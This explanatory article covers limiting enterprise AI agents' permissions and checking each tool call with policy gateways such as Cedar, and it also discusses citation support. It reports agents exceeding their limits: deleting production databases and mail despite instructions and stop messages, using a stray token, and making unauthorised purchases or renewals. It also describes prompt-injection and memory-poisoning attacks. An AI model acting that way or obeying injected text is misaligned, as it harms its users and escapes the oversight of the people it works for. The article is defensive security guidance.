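# Limiting what enterprise AI agents can do and citing sources so users can check their answers

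## What an enterprise AI agent does and how it goes wrong

An enterprise AI agent answers questions and carries out tasks for a company's staff or customers, using the company's own documents and business systems. It consists of a large language model, which only produces text, and software that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions it requests. Companies use agents to answer questions about internal rules, process invoices, change records and handle returns. Mistakes in this work can cost money or mislead people. Companies can guard against them by limiting the actions an agent may take and by having it cite and explain its sources so that a person can check its answers.

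OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security staff, compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent handle the same invoice. The employee notices unusual details and asks someone about them. The program applies fixed rules and stops when it meets something they don't cover. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use and adapts when information is missing. It does this at the speed of software, so it may continue where the employee or the program would have stopped.

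### The agent loop

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses an online retailer as an example in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post about its own product. Suppose the retailer's agent answers questions about returns and can issue refunds. The company policy, the business rules in ordinary language that staff and agents should follow, allows refunds of less than $500 on orders no more than 90 days old. The agent has three tools, or functions it can run: one searches the help pages, one looks up an order and one issues a refund. A customer writes that her coffee grinder arrived broken and that she wants her $120 back.

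The software first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the customer's message. The model then generates either a message for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here, its first output is likely to be a call to search the help pages for the rules on damaged goods. The software runs the search, adds the passages it finds to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Searching and adding passages in this way is called retrieval, and some systems do it once, before the model generates anything. The model might next call a tool to look up the order, then another to refund $120 on it. The software runs each call and adds the result to the prompt. The loop ends when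 the model generates a message with no tool call, telling the customer that the refund is on its way and linking to the page on damaged goods. The customer can then reply.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) and Anthropic's developer documentation describe the same cycle for coding agents, whose tools edit files and run commands instead of moving money.

The model cannot act on the payment system directly. A refund happens only if the software executes the model's call, and the software can refuse. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model decides which tools to call and the developer controls whether the calls run. If a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. AWS concludes that controls belong at this boundary between the model's call and its execution. The prompt has no such boundary between the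 developer's instructions, the customer's messages, the help pages and the order records, which all sit together in one growing text.

### Four failures

The agent might take a forbidden action, such as refunding $700 or refunding an order from last year. The rule depends on an amount and a date that software can look up, so a gateway (software between the agent and its tools that checks every call before it runs) can refuse the call. Action limits work best against this kind of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two real cases. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) attributes the database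 deletion to the lack of any enforced limit to back up the instruction.

Now suppose that the customer has two recent orders of $120 each, a grinder and a kettle, and the agent refunds the kettle instead of the grinder. The amount is under the limit, the date is fine and the order is hers, so every rule permits the wrong refund. A limit can cap the damage from such a mistake but can't prevent it. The company can forbid some wrong actions by writing more rules, for instance that a refund needs an open return on the same order. How many it can forbid depends on how much of the company policy someone has turned into an access policy, the machine-readable rules that determine whether a given tool call may run. OpenAI's guide describes a borderline case in which an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor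 and the amount may both be permissible, but nobody had asked the agent to commit the company to a contract.

A false answer involves no action. If the agent wrongly tells the customer that she cannot return sale goods, she may simply give up, and the gateway has no refund to check. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. Companies can also filter what an agent writes, but a filter for truth has to interpret meaning, and according to Baracaldo, checks of that kind rely on models and carry no guarantee. A citation gives the customer a page to check the answer against. If the page is correct and she reads it, she can see that the answer was false, but the citation doesn't stop the agent from giving a false answer.

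An agent can also give a true answer but cite a source that does not support it. Suppose it correctly tells a customer that she has 90 days, but links to a page about delivery charges. A test that scored only the truth of answers would count this as a success. But if she follows the link, she will see that the page does not match the answer, and she would see the same mismatch if the answer were false, so she still cannot tell whether it is true. If she does not follow the link, she may take the link itself as evidence. This is a failure of citation support, which is whether the cited passage backs the claim. Citation support is separate from citation faithfulness, which is whether the model drew on the passage in producing the claim.

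Sources can also help users catch mistaken actions, but only after the agent has acted. If the agent's closing message links to the order it refunded, the customer may notice that it refunded the kettle by mistake, but by then the money has moved.

### Why an instruction is not an enforced limit

The easiest way to give an agent the $500 rule is to write it into the system prompt as an instruction. An enforced limit is a check in software outside the model, which compares the proposed refund with $500 and blocks the call if the amount is too high. Baracaldo calls relying on instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. She objects to treating instructions as a guarantee, though she is fine with using them to guide the model's plans and sees why developers like them, since they can attempt to enforce any rule that way.

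A model can misapply a rule it has been given, for example by counting the 90 days from delivery when the policy counts from the order. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 breaks rules when requests are designed to make it do so. The tests used simulated business systems with rules such as amount limits, time windows and access to one's own records only, and a second model wrote the hostile requests. With the policy in its prompt, the agent still executed a violating call in 14.8% of these episodes in one test set and 13.2% in another. It also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Without the policy, the violation rate was above 98%, largely because the researchers built the hostile episodes from violating calls that an agent without the policy had made. These violation rates come from requests written to cause trouble,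 so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would set off a violation.

Instructions also fall short when no attacker is involved. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that when the policy was only in the prompt, agents built on leading models, including GPT 5.4, fell well short of completing every simulated airline customer-service task correctly in all four attempts. These results count any wrong outcome as a failure, so they don't show how often the agents broke the policy.

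An instruction can also drop out of the prompt. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a long session approaches that limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive this, and advises them to keep standing rules in a file that the software adds to every request. In February 2026 Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta AI, described losing an instruction this way in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. She had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger summarising. The agent then began deleting mail in bulk and continued despite several messages telling it to stop, until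 she ran to the computer it was running on. The explanation that the summary lost the instruction is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete the emails. An account with permission to read mail but not to delete it would have protected the inbox even if the summary left out the instruction.

An agent can also go wrong through prompt injection, in which it wrongly treats text in a document or message as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the file telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV, and the model does so. For the retailer, the planted text could be in a product review or the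 notes on a return form. Programmers can fix a similar weakness in databases, SQL injection, by making the database treat whatever a user types as data. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, without separating instructions from data. Developers can give some parts of a prompt higher priority than others, as Bolin describes for OpenAI's models, but this only makes the model more likely to follow the right instructions.

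Models have become much harder to mislead in this way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which newer models have since followed: no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios and, in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, against 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These results weaken the argument that agents need limits because attacks often succeed, but they have less effect on the argument based on potential losses. An attacker who wants refunds can keep trying, and a limit outside the model keeps each refund below $500 even when an attempt succeeds. A second model that watches the first can also be defeated. Baracaldo cites an attack called FragFuse, which hides a forbidden instruction in pieces in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated four agents with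 rules in their prompts and three guard systems that relied on models.

Sources with different commercial interests give much the same advice. AWS, which sells a gateway, tells customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor. OpenAI, which sells agents, calls instructions alone "a weak defense". David C, with no product to sell, recommends safeguards that constrain what the system can do and do not run on a language model. Someone may write an enforced limit wrongly or leave open a route to the tool that bypasses the gateway, but the limit does not depend on how the model interprets a text.

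### What counts as reliability

An agent's reliability depends on how well it follows the rules, whether it completes tasks correctly and does so on repeated runs, and whether users catch its errors. An agent can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For example, an agent that refuses every refund follows every rule consistently but doesn't help a customer who needs a refund for a broken grinder.

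Rabanser and colleagues define reliability differently, keeping it separate from accuracy because a highly capable system can still be erratic. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide reliability into consistency, robustness (coping with a tool that times out, or a request in different words), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety, which includes compliance with rules. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Separating accuracy from reliability is useful for research, but a company that deploys a refund agent wants correct refunds, so it would be odd for the company to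 call an agent reliable if it consistently got them wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's results are. For each task, they take the share *p* of repeated runs that succeed and compute (2*p* − 1)², then average over tasks. The result is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time on every task, and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. Another measure, pass^k, is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all of *k* attempts, so an agent that always fails scores 0. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, independently each time, its expected pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

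Neither number measures whether anyone noticed the failures. That depends on the user and the interface as well as the agent, and researchers have to study people using a system to measure it. They use the term "overreliance" for accepting a wrong AI output.

### Where the two measures come from

Question answering with sources grew out of research on search engines. Starting in 1999, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran public evaluations in which a system had to return a supporting document with each answer. In later rounds, graders gave a separate mark to correct answers that the document did not support. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model called WebGPT to search the web and collect quotations for its answers, partly so that graders could check them.

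Limits on an agent's actions come from access control, the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which file or record. Baracaldo traces access control from formal models of information flow, such as Bell–LaPadula, to schemes that grant permissions by a person's role or other attributes. Usually, an enforcement point intercepts each request and passes it to a decision point, which checks it against stored policies and tells the enforcement point whether to allow it. The policies are stored separately from the application, so staff can change them without rewriting it. The Linux kernel has a similar arrangement, and a gateway in front of an agent's tools is another enforcement point.

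Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with narrower permissions tricks it into using its wider ones on their behalf. David C describes the language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. If he is right, it is very important to limit the agent's permissions. The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task needs.

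## Choosing the accounts, tools and data an agent can use

An administrator applies least privilege mostly before the agent runs, by choosing which account it uses, which tools it can call, which documents it can search and where it can send data. These settings rule out whole kinds of action. For example, an agent with no refund tool and no login to the payment system cannot issue refunds.

OpenAI's guide defines three terms for judging such a set-up. The agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, change or send data to. Its effective blast radius is the harm it could still do with the security controls in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious action it can complete before another independent decision is required. For the retailer's agent, the reachable surface includes the help pages, the order records and the refund tool. The $500 limit reduces the blast radius,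 but perhaps by less than it seems, because the agent could issue a hundred refunds of $499 unless another rule stops it.

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send a bad one by itself. But it has already read the sensitive records by then, and it may be able to disclose them another way. OpenAI therefore advises companies to limit what an agent can read as well as what it can send.

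### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent makes each tool call to a business system under some account, and that account's permissions determine what the call can do. The account may belong to the agent, to the person using it or to the employee who built it. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft warns that companies often leave this unclear until something goes wrong. The logs may then show which tool the agent called, but not who authorised the call or under what role.

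Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a written purpose and a named owner. If several agents share one password, investigators can't easily tell which one acted, and shutting one out is slow. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, each agent identity needs at least one sponsor, whom Microsoft describes as a business representative accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether to keep it. A technical owner looks after its configuration and credentials. The company must name the sponsor when it creates the identity because otherwise, Microsoft says, no human is accountable when the agent builds up too many permissions. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, the company's agent-building tool, Copilot Studio, creates these identities automatically for new agents once an administrator enables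 the setting. Existing agents keep an older kind of registration.

An agent with its own identity may still use someone else's permissions. If an employee at the retailer asks about an order and the agent acts as her, it can open only the records she could open herself. This is the default on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for internal service desks, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. However, a user with wide access gives the agent wide access too. A finance director who asks about a $120 refund may also be giving the agent her access to payroll. Salesforce raises the same concern about other companies' agents that connect to its system from outside. Such an agent can create, read, change and delete the same records as its user, and Salesforce's customer can't rely on the agent's internal safeguards.

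ServiceNow's remedy is role masking, described in *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*. An administrator lists the roles an agent may use, and the agent runs only with those the user also has. If the director has roles for refunds, payroll and contracts, and the agent's list contains refunds and returns, the agent runs with only the refunds role. When a workflow hands work to an agent, the software applies the agent's list to the workflow's remaining roles, so masking can only remove roles. Microsoft's business-management software, Business Central, also uses only the permissions that the agent and the user both have, so an agent with permission to read items can't read them for a user who lacks it.

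ServiceNow has separate access control lists for who may start an agent. Its documentation warns that people often mistake these lists for limits on what a running agent can do. If a company allowed only ten trusted employees to start an agent, the agent could still use all the roles of whichever of them started it.

A customer on a public website has no company login that an agent could use. Salesforce, which makes software for managing sales and customer service, uses a "running user", the identity that determines what an agent on its Agentforce platform can access and do. According to a reply to VETHAPRASATH M on Salesforce's user forum, this identity depends on where people reach the agent. The agent works with the employee's access in software where employees have logged in, and with the access of a dedicated agent user in public chat or email. According to Salesforce's *org create agent-user*,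 the reference page for the command that creates such a user, the account has no password, so nobody can log in with it, and it comes with a fixed profile and three standard sets of permissions. An administrator has to add any further access.

A dedicated account has the same access whichever customer is typing. If it can open every customer's orders, its permissions can't stop the agent from showing one customer's orders to another. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Secure Agentforce Implementation* describes an agent that identifies people by email address, even though anyone could enter someone else's. Agentforce lets the builder hide the refund topic from the agent until the customer has passed an identity check. Only trusted system actions can set the variable that stores the result, so a customer can't get past the check by claiming to be verified.

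Copilot Studio also lets an agent run on the login of the employee who built it, whom Microsoft calls the maker. Everyone who uses the agent then uses the maker's access to the connected service. If a payroll manager built an agent this way and shared it with the office, her colleagues could retrieve records that only she is allowed to see. Administrators can forbid maker logins, but every tool in the affected environment then immediately starts asking each user to sign in. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in.

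The same difficulty arises on any platform where agents work unattended. AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, the security documentation for Amazon's workplace assistant, distinguishes actions a user requests, which run with the user's own credentials, from automated workflows, which run with a service-level credential. A workflow can reach anything that credential permits, no matter who created the workflow. Because the user's permissions no longer limit what the workflow can do, the credential itself needs to be narrow. The company may also lose track of who asked for what. Glean, an enterprise search company whose agents can use shared credentials, deals with this by logging the person or schedule that started each run.

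### Tools, write access and destinations

Microsoft recommends building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around teams or the organisation chart. The retailer could have one role for looking up orders and another for issuing refunds, and an agent that only answers questions about returns would get only the first. Microsoft also advises companies to use separate roles or tools for reading and writing, and to restrict each role to particular sites, data and operations.

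A list of allowed tools, or allowlist, narrows the agent's choices further, which is useful because access to a service usually allows more than a given task requires. OpenAI points out that searching tickets, changing records, sending them outside the company and administering the ticket system carry different risks, though a single integration may offer them all. In Amazon Quick, an administrator can connect the assistant to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for offering tools to agents. Quick lists the outside server's tools and leaves them off until someone turns them on. AWS doesn't assess whether the server is trustworthy, and it lets administrators connect without authentication.

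Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent keeps its access. In OpenAI's design, the software creates a token for each task and binds it to the agent and the person who requested the task. It then exchanges the token for credentials that soon expire and allow only one action on one resource. For the broken grinder, the agent might have refund permission for a few minutes and then return to read-only access. Microsoft describes the same pattern and recommends keeping the agent's identity stable as temporary permissions are added and removed.

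Even when credentials expire automatically, security staff need to be able to both stop a task and revoke its credential. OpenAI notes that stopping a task may leave its token valid in another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The credential should also stay out of the prompt. Glean adds it on its own servers, and only to requests sent to the approved domain. The model never receives the credential, so customers can't persuade the agent to reveal it.

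Limits on destinations control where an agent can send data it has read. In Copilot Studio, administrators set these limits through data policies, sorting connectors (the platform's links to services and features) into three groups: business, non-business and blocked. An agent can't use a blocked connector, and it can't combine business with non-business connectors, because data may not pass between the groups. The retailer could put its order system and document store in the business group and social networks in the non-business group, so that no agent could both read orders and post to a social network.

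The same policies cover several features that don't look like connections to other services. An administrator can block whole types of knowledge source, event triggers that start an agent without a person prompting it, and publishing channels such as Facebook or WhatsApp. The administrator can also allow web requests to particular addresses instead of blocking all web requests. If an agent breaks a policy, its maker sees an error message and can't publish it.

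Microsoft has enforced data policies for all customers since early 2025, but enforcement has no effect until an administrator writes a policy. Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities* states that every maker can use every connector by default. It argues for blocking connectors in advance because a company would otherwise depend on human reviewers to catch every capability an agent shouldn't have. If an administrator writes a policy after agents are already in use, any agents that violate it stop working.

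Limits on actions and destinations matter most when an agent reads text from strangers. According to AWS, hostile content poses a risk when an assistant can both read material from outside the company's control and take a consequential action. A company can limit either one, but the retailer's agent has to read customers' messages, so limiting its actions is more practical. AWS counts even a web search as an action with outside effects, because the query includes some of the conversation.

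The platforms differ in what they leave open before anyone changes a setting:

| Platform | Open by default | Closed by default |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | All connectors, for all makers; tools that run on the maker's login | Anonymous chat, though the maker can allow it |
| Agentforce | For logged-in staff, whatever the employee can access | For a dedicated agent user, anything beyond its basic permissions |
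| ServiceNow | The user's own roles, unless an administrator masks some | Starting the agent, except for users with specified roles |
| Amazon Quick | New AI features, unless an administrator has chosen to deny them | Tools on a newly connected MCP server |

### Knowledge sources as a limit on answers

An administrator or maker also chooses the documents and sites that an agent searches. If the retailer includes the current help pages and leaves out last year's returns policy, the agent can't retrieve the old rules.

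The account an agent uses also affects what each user can see. In Copilot Studio, an agent searches SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, with the user's identity and shows only content that the user can open. Microsoft applies the same check to Dataverse, its business database, and to company data that its search service has indexed. Two employees can therefore get different answers to the same question, and the one with less access may not know that anything is missing.

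Uploaded documents have no such check. Microsoft warns users of Agent Builder, a simpler tool within Microsoft 365 Copilot, that anyone with access to an agent can also access the information in its uploaded files. A manager who uploads a copy of a restricted SharePoint file opens its contents to all the agent's users, whereas adding the original from SharePoint would have kept the restriction. However, if the uploaded file has a sensitivity label, people without the right to extract content under that label can't use the agent.

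When administrators create a knowledge base in Amazon Quick, they choose whether to enable document permissions, and the company can't change that setting later. If permissions are enabled, Quick applies those it has synchronised from stores such as SharePoint or Google Drive to every search, and returns no documents if it can't evaluate them. If permissions are not enabled, Quick doesn't check access to individual documents.

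A model can also answer from what it learned in training, and Copilot Studio has a setting for this. The setting is named "Use general knowledge" in some of the documentation and "Allow ungrounded responses" in Microsoft's overview of the product's generative features. Microsoft says that when it is on, the agent draws on both its sources and the model's general knowledge, and relies on the model when the sources contain no answer. If a customer asked the retailer's agent about returning a gift card and no help page covered gift cards, the agent would still answer, but it might describe what shops usually do, which could differ from this shop's rules.

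Microsoft's *Generative Answers*, a training exercise, has makers begin by turning off what it calls the default AI knowledge, which suggests that the setting starts on. With it off, the agent should answer only from its sources, so it will leave more questions unanswered. Web search has a separate switch. When web search is on, the agent searches every public site that Bing indexes and mixes the results with those from the websites the maker chose. A company that wants answers only from its own documents has to turn off both settings.

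Even then, the model's training can affect the answers. A Microsoft support note describes a customer whose agent kept mixing learned knowledge into its answers after the customer had turned the setting off. The note says the setting "may not be functioning as intended" and recommends checking the configuration and watching for questions that trigger the problem. It doesn't establish the cause, but some mixing is unsurprising because the same trained model still reads the passages and writes the answer, and turning the setting off doesn't remove what the model has learned.

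The names of such settings can mislead too. Agent Builder has a toggle labelled "Only use specified sources", but according to Microsoft's documentation, it only gives those sources priority for questions that need a search, and Agent Builder can't block general knowledge. Wong (2025) reported in *Generative answers node “Search only selected sources” still uses unselected sources* that he had set one step of a Copilot Studio agent to search a single Excel file, but the replies still included content from a SharePoint site he had added to the agent as a whole.

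Source settings therefore limit what the agent retrieves more firmly than what it writes. Leaving a salary file out of the sources keeps it out of the prompt, but an answer about returns may not match the returns page even when that page is included. Microsoft's preview documentation for voice agents makes a similar distinction. For a refund, the model gathers the details and the company's own system checks eligibility. When the agent answers from documents, the model decides what to write, and the only enforcement Microsoft lists is the scope of the sources.

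### How access grows

An agent's permissions tend to broaden over time. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick and the agent only needs to look things up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of designing a new role, the team grants more access than the task needs. Microsoft says the quickest way to create a lasting risk is to give an agent an owner's or administrator's role so that a pilot can go ahead, and then never review it. Temporary access also becomes permanent if nobody sets an expiry date.

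An agent's access can also grow without anyone at the company changing its role. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination, and advises keeping the new function off until its owner has reviewed it. Salesforce tells administrators to check the role hierarchy and organisation-wide sharing settings regularly, because these can unintentionally widen an agent's access.

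Some permissions are harmless separately but risky together. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and send email can send those records to a stranger. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each integration may look low-risk to the person who approves it, but nobody has approved what the agent can do with information combined from all four. The number of combinations rises quickly as tools are added. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and harmful sequences may involve three or more tools. Microsoft recommends software that analyses an agent's permissions together, and OpenAI recommends testing combinations as well as single tools.

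Both companies also advise a new review whenever an agent's work changes substantially. These reviews take staff time. OpenAI also cautions that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards tools their employer doesn't govern. It suggests starting an agent with a clearly defined purpose and narrow access, then expanding the access as evidence accumulates that the limits work.

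### Incidents caused by excessive access

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The count also leaves out agents that ran without trouble, so readers can't tell from it how common such damage is or how companies usually set permissions. Two incidents with fuller public accounts show how agents ended up with too much access.

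In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The newspaper's unnamed sources also said that the AI's output had not gone through the approval that human work usually would, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

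The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive step and a badly configured role can let that step succeed. Amazon responded by adding access safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets into production systems, which serve customers.

The other incident happened in April 2026 at Railway, a company that hosts software and databases. Abdelwahab describes it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog. A customer's AI agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it decided to delete a storage volume that held the customer's production database. It found a Railway access token on the user's machine and sent the deletion command directly to Railway's API, the interface that other programs use. Railway's web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the API deleted the volume immediately.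 The command also made the backups appear to be gone, although Railway later recovered all the data.

The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, quotes the founder of PocketOS, the customer, as saying that his company created the token only to add and remove web domains. He says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete production data. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or workspace, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

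An allowlist of Railway tools would not have been enough, because the agent could also run commands and read files on the user's machine, including every credential stored there. OpenAI's guide warns that an agent that can run arbitrary commands and connect to any outside address can bypass higher-level controls. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This overstates the protection, since an agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

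Railway's change to the API does more to limit the damage. Deletions sent through it now take effect after 48 hours, as does the removal of backups. An agent with a token that has too many permissions can still send the same command, but the customer has two days to undo it.

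## Checking each tool call against fixed rules

An agent's account and tool list determine which tools it can call, but usually not what it can do with them. If the retailer's agent can use the refund tool to pay back $120 for a grinder, it can also use it to pay back $12,000. A gateway checks the arguments of each call, so it can allow the first refund and refuse the second.

Amazon offers such a gateway as part of AgentCore, its service for building and running agents. AgentCore Policy, the component that checks the rules, has been generally available since March 2026, when AWS announced it in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. Security and compliance staff can set the rules without touching the agent's code, and can write them in Cedar, an open-source language AWS developed for access control in ordinary applications. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*,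 the product's main language is now Dogwood, which accepts every Cedar rule unchanged and adds more kinds of conditions. The refund rules below need only Cedar.

### The parts of a rule

A Cedar rule, which AWS calls a policy, has an effect (permit or forbid), a principal (who is calling), an action (which tool), a resource (which gateway the call goes through) and usually a condition. The retailer's company policy on refunds becomes two rules:

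| Part | Amount rule | Age rule |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Permit | Forbid |
| Principal | Anyone | Anyone |
| Action | Issue a refund | Issue a refund |
| Resource | Any gateway | Any gateway |
| Condition | The amount is less than $500 | The order date plus 90 days is earlier than now |

A real company would probably name a principal as well, so that only the customer-service agent could issue refunds.

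AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how the gateway checks a $450 refund. The gateway takes the principal from the call's login token, the action from the tool's name, and the order number and amount from the call's arguments. It combines these into a request and evaluates every applicable rule against it.

### How the gateway decides

The decision procedure in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is short. If any forbid rule matches the request, the gateway denies it. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the gateway allows it. If nothing matches, the gateway denies it, so a gateway whose rule set is empty refuses every call. In other words:

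allow(request) = (some permit rule matches) and not (some forbid rule matches)

The order of the rules does not matter, because the result depends only on whether any rule matches, and no rule refers to another. An administrator can therefore add a rule without working out where it belongs in a list.

Applied to three refunds, the procedure gives:

| Refund | Age of order | Does the amount rule match? | Does the age rule match? | Decision |
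|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 30 days | Yes | No | Allowed |
| $120 | 120 days | Yes | Yes | Denied |
| $620 | 30 days | No | No | Denied |

The gateway blocks the $120 refund on the old order because a rule forbids it, and the $620 refund only because no rule permits it. If the retailer later permits supervisors to refund up to $1,000, a supervisor's $620 refund at 30 days will go through, but the $120 refund at 120 days will still fail, whoever asks for it. This is why a company needs forbid rules even though the gateway denies everything by default. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends them for restrictions that a broader permit rule must never override by mistake.

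Exceptions to a forbid rule are easy to misread because they lift the ban without granting permission. Say the retailer rewrites the age rule to forbid refunds on orders over 90 days old unless the caller is a manager. A manager can then refund $120 on a 120-day-old order because the amount rule permits it, but she can't refund $620 because no permit rule covers that amount.

The same logic provides an emergency stop. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an example of a single forbid rule with no conditions, which blocks every tool call through the gateway regardless of any permit rules. A narrower forbid rule disables only one tool.

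### What the gateway misses by judging one call at a time

Now suppose the agent issues five refunds of $499 on recent orders. Each is under $500, so the gateway allows all five and the retailer pays out $2,495. Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls, so it gives identical requests the same answer every time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) points out that auditing and automated analysis of the rules both depend on this property. Dogwood can also limit running totals, but the formal analysis available for Cedar doesn't cover rules of that kind.

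Lowering the limit to $200 wouldn't solve the problem. The agent could still make five refunds of $199, and the retailer would also block every legitimate refund for a more expensive appliance.

The mistaken refund for the kettle passes too, because neither rule checks the order number. Adding the number to a rule wouldn't be enough by itself, since the rule would need something to compare it with. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the rules draw on the caller's identity and the tool's input parameters. Neither contains the customer's complaint, so the gateway can't determine which order she meant.

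### Signed facts and arguments the model writes

The model writes the arguments of a tool call, but it doesn't write the identity token and can't alter it, so a company can trust the identity more than the arguments. An identity service issues the token when a person or program logs in. The token lists facts such as a username and role, and the service signs it digitally, so changing any of those facts makes the signature invalid.

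In an AWS example, a rule permits a bulk discount if the customer is in the platinum tier and orders at least 50 items, except for limited-edition and seasonal products. The tier comes from the token, while the quantity and product types come from the call. A customer might wrongly convince the agent that she is a platinum member, but the gateway would read her actual tier from the token and refuse the discount.

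Some arguments are safe to rely on even though the model writes them. For example, the refund tool pays exactly the amount in the call, so the model can't get a larger payment past the limit by writing a smaller amount.

The order date, by contrast, is already recorded in the order system, but in AWS's example the gateway reads it from the call's arguments. AWS states that the age rule will deny any refund issued more than 90 days after the order date, but this holds only if the date in the call is correct. If the model writes last month's date for an order from last year, whether by mistake or because of a prompt injection, the rule doesn't match and the gateway allows the refund.

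The retailer can close this gap by having the refund tool look up the date from the order number and reject refunds for old orders. It could also do the lookup at the gateway. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes "interceptors", custom code that validates calls at the gateway alongside the fixed rules. Either way, part of the check relies on ordinary program code, which Cedar's analysis tools don't cover.

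The signed information in a token may be accurate but describe the wrong party. In AWS's $450 example, the username in the token is "refund-agent", which looks like an account for the agent rather than the customer. A rule can use it to check that the refund agent is calling, but not whose order is involved. If customers logged in and the gateway received their tokens, the retailer could add a customer-number argument to its tools and require it to match the number in the token. The tools would then have to act only on that customer's orders.

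### Hiding tools and testing rules

The rules also affect which tools appear in the model's prompt. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current rules would deny regardless of the arguments. It identifies them through partial evaluation, which means evaluating the rules using the known parts of a request and treating the rest as unknown. If the retailer suspended refunds with a forbid rule, the refund tool would disappear from the list and its description would not enter the prompt. The model would then have no reason to call the tool, and if it generated a call anyway, the gateway would still check and deny it.

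Hiding a tool doesn't help when the arguments determine whether a call is allowed. The retailer's two rules allow some refunds, so the refund tool stays on the list, and the agent may promise a customer $620 before the check blocks the refund.

A new rule can block legitimate work. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to test a rule before enforcing it. In this mode, the gateway evaluates the rule against real calls and records the result, but the rule doesn't affect which calls are allowed. The software also counts the calls on which the rule would have changed the decision. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as the sign that a rule won't block current traffic. The retailer could run the age rule this way for two weeks, review the refunds it would have stopped, and then start enforcing it.

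A count of zero suggests that the rule won't disrupt normal work, but it is little evidence of protection, because a rule too loose to stop anything also scores zero. The retailer should therefore send some test calls that ought to fail. A two-week trial in October will also miss customers who return Christmas presents in January. AWS evaluates each trial rule with the enforced rules but not with other trial rules, so the count can miss the combined effect of two trial rules.

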